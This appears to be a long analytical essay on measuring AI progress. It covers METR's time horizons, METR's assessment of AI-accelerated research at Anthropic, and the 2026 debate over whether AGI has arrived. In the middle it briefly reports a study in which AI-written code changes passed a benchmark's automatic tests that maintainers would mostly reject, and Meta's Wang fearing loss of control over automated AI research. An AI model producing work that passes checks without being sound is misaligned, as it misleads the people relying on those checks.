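Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR built the original scale from three sets of tasks, ranging from software steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems that can take an expert eight hours. METR then compares a model's successes and failures with the human times and estimates the task length, or horizon, at which its success rate falls to 50 percent. A model with a five-hour horizon therefore fails on half of the tasks that take a person five hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

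The measured horizon depends heavily on the choice of a 50 percent success rate. At 80 percent, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon falls to 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

"Twice as fast" on this scale also means twice as many doublings in a given period. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, and *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent doubling time at about three and a half months. Starting from one hour, a model line would reach about 3.3 hours after a year at the old pace and almost 11 hours at the new one, which is more than three times as long.

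### METR's assessment

METR judged Anthropic's progress mainly on a different scale with the same purpose. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic also applies its own version, AECI, to unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work with the company, from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw internal benchmark scores, figures on training methods and computing power, staff numbers, code output, surveys and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

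METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering other evidence as well, it concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the older scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration would not be real.

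The result also depends on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old pace. That pattern no longer fits once the internal models are included. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace fits quite well. On that reading, progress has sped up, but its pace has not doubled.

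Another difficulty is that Anthropic and METR use different baselines. Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, while METR compares recent progress with a period that it thinks may have been unusually slow. If the fastest earlier rate was 20 percent above METR's baseline, progress at 1.9 times METR's baseline would be only about 1.6 times Anthropic's.

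### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably contributed heavily when the acceleration began in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does not yet make the main contributions on its own.

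If the pace has doubled and 80 percent of the increase comes from AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.67. This would meet the threshold if AI has to cause only most of the doubling, but not if it has to cause all of it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met the threshold.

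A serious alternative explanation is that the speedup came from reasoning models, which are trained to reason step by step. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, commenting on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced these models. AI agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly about a year later, perhaps because it was late in getting the same benefit. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve roughly two to three times as fast as others, which makes the explanation plausible.

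According to Rodriguez, METR thinks a new method or a burst of hiring could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This reply is weaker against nostalgebraist's argument, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. METR may have better evidence that AI is responsible, but Anthropic redacted most of it.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. An earlier study of AI use (METR, 2026) gives one reason. A gain in speed overstates the gain in useful work because people take on extra tasks that AI makes quick, even ones that would not otherwise have been worth doing.

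Still, a twelvefold gain for researchers is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra argues that progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If each accounted for half of the earlier pace and computing power kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods had accounted for two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

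Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in methods. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration, labour must increase by a factor of about 4 to 9, or perhaps 10 once the easiest discoveries are gone. The staff's figure of 12 is close to this, but it supports the model only mildly because the polls are so unreliable.

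Under the same assumptions, if researchers became twice as productive, methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would speed up by only about 20 percent. This gap between productivity and progress is why Anthropic had to clarify its policy.

Kwa (2026), also of METR, notes that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding had taken half of their time and research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only have doubled their output of both. The eightfold rise means that they found uses for much more code, and Kwa concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. This assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

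### Whether faster progress on tasks is enough

A computer or a grader can check the answers to well-specified tasks, but much of research, such as choosing a question or recognising a misleading result, is hard to score. METR's *Notes* summarises a March 2026 study in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. A model can therefore improve quickly on the benchmark without its usefulness improving as much.

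METR accepts that AECI's focus on checkable tasks may exaggerate the acceleration, though it also saw signs that the index sometimes understated real-world gains. That focus is a problem for using the estimate to settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold, which concerns overall capabilities, but it does not refute the estimate. The threshold also does not require faster science in general. AI research could double its pace, for example, without clinical trials getting any faster.

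METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident of this and changed its mind several times during the assessment. If better models keep speeding up research, the pace could rise well beyond a doubling. That possibility matters more for safety than whether today's figure is 1.7 or 2.

### OpenAI's research assistant

In October 2025, OpenAI announced the related goals of building an automated research assistant, at about the level of an intern, by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI now says it is "making strong progress" towards the 2028 goal.

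That is not evidence about the 2026 goal, which is hard to judge. If an assistant only has to help researchers, Anthropic's experience suggests that existing models already qualify. If it has to complete an intern's projects without supervision, someone must choose the projects and decide how often it may fail. Neither goal specifies a rate of progress, so OpenAI could meet both without showing that its research had sped up.

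### Who can check the claim

Anthropic's threshold has a clear advantage over Brockman's "AGI era" because the company attached precautions to it in advance. Those precautions also give Anthropic a reason to delay declaring that it has reached the threshold, though an early declaration could help it sell shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the company's October filing as putting self-improving AI at the core of its business plan.

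Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much can depend on the company's wording. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but also that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from one of the report's main indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

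METR did for Anthropic roughly what the expert panel was supposed to do for OpenAI and Microsoft, but it could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. It could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR is worried about. That is a good reason to withhold research methods but a weaker one to withhold evidence of how much AI contributes, unless the two can't be separated. Tests run by outsiders,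 such as the one ARC Prize has considered for self-improving AI, could help.

The November filing is even harder to check, because it rests on an expectation. Its wording also meant that Anthropic did not have to concede that its July models had met the threshold. Still, an expectation is a sensible trigger for precautions, because it takes a year to observe two years of progress in one year, and the faster models would already exist by then.

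A company's expectation can be tested later if the company records it precisely. METR has seen Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and could compare them with the results, but the public can't. Anthropic could publish the AECI score it expects by a given date, along with the score it would expect if AI gave its researchers no help. Only the first forecast could ever be checked against a result, because Anthropic will not stop using AI in its research to test the second.

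## Whether there is a threshold to cross

Anthropic could announce that it had met its research threshold because it had written that threshold down. AGI has no agreed threshold, and researchers disagree about whether it could have one. Some think AI reached AGI years ago. Others doubt that any single level of ability would have the effects people expect from AGI, or that human intelligence is general enough to set the standard. Others find the term vague but useful.

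### The case that AGI already exists

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, made this case in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compared that year's language models to ENIAC, an electronic computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it was general-purpose, which earlier machines were not. In the same way, a model could be the first general AI and still make simple mistakes.

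The essay describes language models as general in their topics, tasks, kinds of data, languages and ability to follow new instructions. Its argument depends mostly on the last of these. Older AI systems did only what engineers had trained them to do, but a language model can attempt a task that someone has just made up, such as finding opposites with the same number of letters ("give" and "take"). In September 2026 Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much wider abilities. In people, by contrast, brain damage can take away speech and leave chess and mathematics intact.

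Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also warn that an apparent leap in ability may come from a test's scoring rule. A test of five-digit arithmetic that gives no credit for partly correct answers can show a sudden jump even when the model is improving steadily.

They therefore regard general intelligence as continuous and prefer a scorecard to a yes-or-no verdict, but they also see a real break between narrow and general systems. Both can be true if the range of tasks a system can attempt jumps at some point while its performance on them improves gradually. But then an employer would learn very little from knowing that a system had crossed the threshold, because crossing it guarantees no particular level of performance.

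In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) answered by recalling that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision would take a summer to solve. Past mistaken predictions are a reason for caution, but they aren't evidence about what the models of 2023 could do. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, Sloan (2026) agrees that AI has become general but thinks nobody will ever know exactly when, or which company's model was first.

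Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego made a more demanding case in *Nature* in February 2026. They sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Johnson, writing for the university. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, where the evidence includes a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time. The second, expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third, superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and his colleagues think leading models have met the first two, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

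A revised version of *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) replies that a series of tests is only as good as each test in it. It adds that a score mixes a system's capacity with its exposure to the material, and that nobody can separate the two without knowing what was in the training data. One of its examples, very low scores on the second version of ARC-AGI, is out of date because models have since mastered that test. The point about exposure also applies less to a new mathematical proof, which no training data could have contained.

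The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour at all. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he points out that a large enough table of prepared answers could pass any test taken at a keyboard without being intelligent. The table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but his point is about the concept. This is a good objection to treating behaviour as proof of intelligence, but it has little force against most definitions of AGI, which concern what a system can do. *Turing cycles* (2026), another philosophical reply, criticises Chen and his colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

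### What current systems still lack

One common objection is that models don't learn from experience. *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a model that has to use a software library released after its training. With enough help it may succeed, but the model doesn't change, so the next user has to give the same help.

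Current systems partly get around this by keeping records of their work, which helped GPT-6 Astra greatly on ARC-AGI-3. A system can use these records to apply a lesson from one day to the next, but a lesson from one customer's project doesn't reach another customer unless the developer retrains the model or shares the records.

Models also need far more data than people do. Chen and his colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who reached it in a year. That is true of skill, but it doesn't answer Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficient learning. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would reason much better.

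Bach's standard counts everything a system has ever read, and by that count today's models are extremely inefficient. The result can be very different if we count only what a trained model needs to learn something new. On ARC-AGI-3's levels, for example, Astra used about half as many moves as the human baseline.

The *Nature* article calls the demand for a body anthropocentric and cites the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose intelligence nobody doubted although he could barely move. But the article itself defines general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Daniel Story, a commenter at Daily Nous, finds it odd to adopt a human standard and then dismiss part of it as human bias. The gap in physical skill is real, but it counts against AGI only under definitions that include such skill, as Hassabis's does and DeepMind's levels do not.

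The objection about creativity has weakened fastest. In September, Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Even so, it is hard to think of a better candidate than this proof for the third tier in the *Nature* article.

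### "AGI is not a milestone"

In their AI Snake Oil essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a more competent version of o3 might meet some definitions of AGI. It could beat any human at chess, for example, by downloading a chess program. But they deny that anything important would follow from a system counting as AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor start their argument with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because its explosion was unmistakable and its use changed the world at once. They think AGI has neither property, although people expect it to be similar.

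They argue that people care about AGI because of its expected effects, but a definition that anyone can apply at release has to refer to the system itself. Those effects also depend on products, training, laws and habits that others have yet to create or change. A system can't outperform medical researchers, for instance, if society won't let it run experiments on patients. They conclude that nobody can tell at release whether a system will transform the world, and that a company declaring AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act.

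For the economy, this is the familiar lag between capability and output. For safety, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what its surroundings let it change. A model that understands banking software has a capability, and it gains power when a bank gives it the passwords. They argue that people can withhold power however capable the system becomes, and that business incentives and regulation will favour doing so.

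They make one exception for AI that improves itself. It might produce sudden effects, so they want early warning systems for it. But they point out that a system could be AGI without being close to improving itself, or the other way round.

### How the argument fared in 2026

Some of the year's events support the view that AGI has no clear threshold. If AGI were like an atomic bomb, nobody would have needed to argue in September about whether Brockman and Huang were right. Their announcements also had no obvious effect on the economy.

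The Riemann proof also fits the AI Snake Oil essay's claim that producing new findings is not the bottleneck in science. Tesla Mag's *« La superintelligence arrive »* (2026) reports that the proof took up about 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and would fill more than 250,000 pages in ordinary language. Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered all of it, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that nobody knew why the theorem was true. People may take much longer to understand the proof than computers took to check it. But this bottleneck may shrink too, since by 25 November the proof had been cut to 76,000 lines, about 230 times shorter, and Michael Rubinstein had confirmed that version by computer.

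Computer security is harder to reconcile with the essay. In *AI #191*, thezvi calls one day in October probably the worst in the history of cybersecurity so far. A leak had revealed a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, a day before the fix was due. According to The Next Web, security researchers had found such flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. An attacker with a similar model doesn't have to wait for businesses to adopt AI, and organisations that are slow to adopt it are also slow to install fixes. Slow diffusion therefore delays many of AI's benefits without delaying this kind of harm.

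oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes a related objection. She thinks Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is like earlier technologies, and she warns against slowing down defences while attackers speed up.

Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly reply that finding software flaws doesn't require AGI, since a system that was good at code and useless at everything else could do it. The October flaw therefore doesn't support treating AGI as a milestone, but it does weaken their broader claim that no level of capability has special significance. Anthropic's research threshold, which the company tied to specific precautions, also weakens that claim.

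Their more recent writing puts more weight on defence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of that transformation. They call resilience the most neglected protection against AI's risks and announce a research organisation whose topics will include the prospects for self-improving AI.

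### Dropping AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, want researchers to give up AGI as an aim. They identify six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- People use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- A vague goal makes experiments hard to refute.
- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
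- Money, fashion or luck decides which goals the field pursues.
- The promise of a system that can do everything lets developers put off deciding what it is for.
- The people affected, and experts from other fields, have little say.

They recommend more specific goals, a greater variety of them, and a wider group of people to choose them.

The paper considers the reply that researchers should improve the definition of AGI instead, and accepts that DeepMind's levels avoid some of the traps. But it argues that AGI appeals to people mainly because it offers one goal for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. It also says the words "general" and "intelligence" are likely to encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them.

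The advice to be specific is sound, and the history of the OpenAI contract supports it. The paper is less convincing when it suggests that, if the field must have one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and almost any company can claim to be pursuing it already. Changing the goals of research also wouldn't settle whether AGI exists, since someone could believe that it arrived in 2023 and still think it was a bad goal.

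### Whether human intelligence is general

Another objection is that the standard itself is a mistake. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are specialists in the tasks that helped their ancestors survive. Its main example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, who is brilliant compared with other people but easily beaten by a program running on an ordinary computer. On this account, we think he is good at chess because we are all bad at it, and we feel general because we can't see our own blind spots.

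Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied in December 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a human brain, given enough time, memory and data, could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both sides have a point, but much of their dispute is about the word "general". A general practitioner treats many illnesses but not every possible one, and the title still makes sense. The objection is a bigger problem for the *Nature* article, which assumes that people have general intelligence and sets aside the view that they don't. At Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran identified this assumption as the important step. Chen and his colleagues could still say that models are about as broad as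 a person, whatever we call that breadth.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would qualify if it could learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure how fast it learns. They prefer this measure to the performance-based definition in OpenAI's Charter because testing performance requires an ever-growing list of tasks.

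But a test of learning speed needs a list of tasks too. If one system learns chess in an hour and never learns plumbing, while another takes a month to learn each, someone has to decide which is more adaptable. The proposal also covers only tasks that have "utility", a word the paper deliberately leaves undefined.

Goldfeder and colleagues advise developers to build specialists, arguing that a system with limited resources does better if it concentrates them. They say an AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. The Riemann proof complicates this advice because it came from Claude, a family of general-purpose models. They could reply that large models often develop specialised parts, but if so, building a single general product may be a good way to get specialists.

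They also argue that models which predict text piece by piece become unreliable over long tasks because small chances of error multiply, as in the 20-step freelance project. At one error per million lines, a proof of 17.4 million lines would have about a 1 in 36 million chance of being flawless, yet the proof exists. The argument leaves out repairs. Lean rejects faulty steps, so a model can fix them before they accumulate. Being able to fix errors this way may also help explain why AI mastered mathematics before driving, since a car can't undo a turn into traffic.

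Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, has a stake in its conclusion. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", which learn to predict the consequences of actions. The paper recommends the same approach. Nvidia, whose chief executive says AGI has arrived, has invested in AMI Labs.

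### Driving to the Bay Area

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area. "The Bay Area" works as a destination for someone setting out from far away. People disagree more about where it begins as they get closer, but it is still a real place.

The comparison explains why a vague term could guide research for twenty years and then cause so many arguments in 2026. It also fits the *Nature* article, which accepts that any exact threshold is arbitrary but says we can recognise clear cases, such as a person on one side and a pocket calculator on the other. A contract or a safety rule, however, needs more than a destination, so someone has to set a threshold.

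Disagreement alone doesn't prove that AGI is near, since people would also argue about where it begins if companies had started using the term for something else. The comparison with driving into the Bay Area also fails in two ways. Everyone agrees that San Francisco is in the Bay Area, but no existing AI system is undisputedly AGI. And a car arrives all at once, whereas AI can reach human level in mathematics many years before it does in housework.

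### Musk, LeCun and the Riemann hypothesis

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, the commentator Liv Boeree joked on X that a nineteenth-century question about the zeros of a function now affected the value of a trillion-dollar company. Musk replied, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" (Mint, *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*). El Cronista (2026) notes that Musk did not name a model or give specific evidence.

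LeCun answered a few hours later. In his post, reproduced by NDTV (2026), he pointed out that no car can yet drive itself everywhere without human help (level 5 autonomy), although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots can't match an untrained eight-year-old, or even a cat, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

Musk's evidence was too narrow, because superintelligence has to extend to most or all fields and the proof he cited is in only one. LeCun's examples show that AI is not ahead in all fields, but it could still be ahead in most. His examples are an even weaker objection when AGI is defined to exclude physical tasks.

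Other users told LeCun that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 100,000 hours. LeCun said Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, has billions of hours of driving data, so even by this count the teenager needs at least 10,000 times fewer hours. To explain the gap, these users would also have to count what evolution has built into the human brain, and nobody knows how to convert that into hours.

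Another user said that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers and drive better than people. In *At least an equal level of data efficiency*, a 2025 forum discussion, one participant makes the same point about Waymo, a robotaxi company. Waymo made the problem easier by limiting where its cars can go, but it still automated a lot of human work without AGI.

LeCun himself had made a similar point in 2022, when he told ZDNET in *Meta's AI guru LeCun* that level-5 cars might well arrive without common sense if companies did enough special engineering. A car that drove itself everywhere would therefore not convince him that AI was generally intelligent. The lack of such a car can still be evidence of a gap, because teenagers learn to drive without the special engineering. He was also already comparing AI to cats in 2022. Either AI has made little progress since then on what cats can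 do, or the comparison is a poor measure of other kinds of progress.

On the same day as Musk's post, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a fuller argument. He considers the proof a greater intellectual feat than anything people have achieved. In Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he says raw intelligence no longer limits models in other fields, where they had mainly lacked specialised knowledge and context. He expects them to automate all AI research soon, and fears that people will lose control of the result.

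Wang's argument assumes that tasks lie on a single scale of difficulty, so that a system that can do the hardest can do the rest. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. People compare GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever teenager, but machines need not acquire abilities in the order children do.

That goes a little too far, because Desai and colleagues found that tests of supposedly different abilities often rank models in much the same order. A single scale therefore captures much of the difference between models. This doesn't mean that the same tasks are hard for people and models. In the month of the proof, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Remote Labor Index, yet it failed 59 percent of projects that ordinary freelancers had completed.

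### Jagged ability and a single date

When ability is this jagged, the date AGI arrives would depend on how many abilities a single threshold required, even if everyone agreed on what to measure. Suppose general intelligence consists of ten abilities, and AI reaches human level in them in 2022, 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026, 2026, 2028, 2031, 2035 and 2045. If AGI requires most of them, it arrives in 2026. If it requires nine, it arrives in 2035, and if it requires all ten, in 2045. If all ten instead reached human level between 2026 and 2028, the three dates would differ by at most two years.

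In the uneven case, a system that met the strictest rule in 2045 would have overtaken people at its best ability 23 years earlier and kept improving at it since. By then it would probably be superintelligent in most respects, which may be one reason people have begun to use "AGI" to mean superintelligence. The uneven case also supports the AI Snake Oil essay's prediction that AI will transform society long before it resembles a person in every way.

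The same essay suggests that people who disagreed about o3 were thinking of different kinds of work. In 2026, a programmer and a nurse can judge the same model by their own jobs and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

Which ability matters most depends on the decision. An employer who wants to hand over a whole job has to consider the system's weakest relevant skill, because one missing skill can make the others useless. A government worried about attacks on software has to watch for a single strong skill. If AGI means human level in most abilities, an employer who waits for it may still hand over the job too soon.
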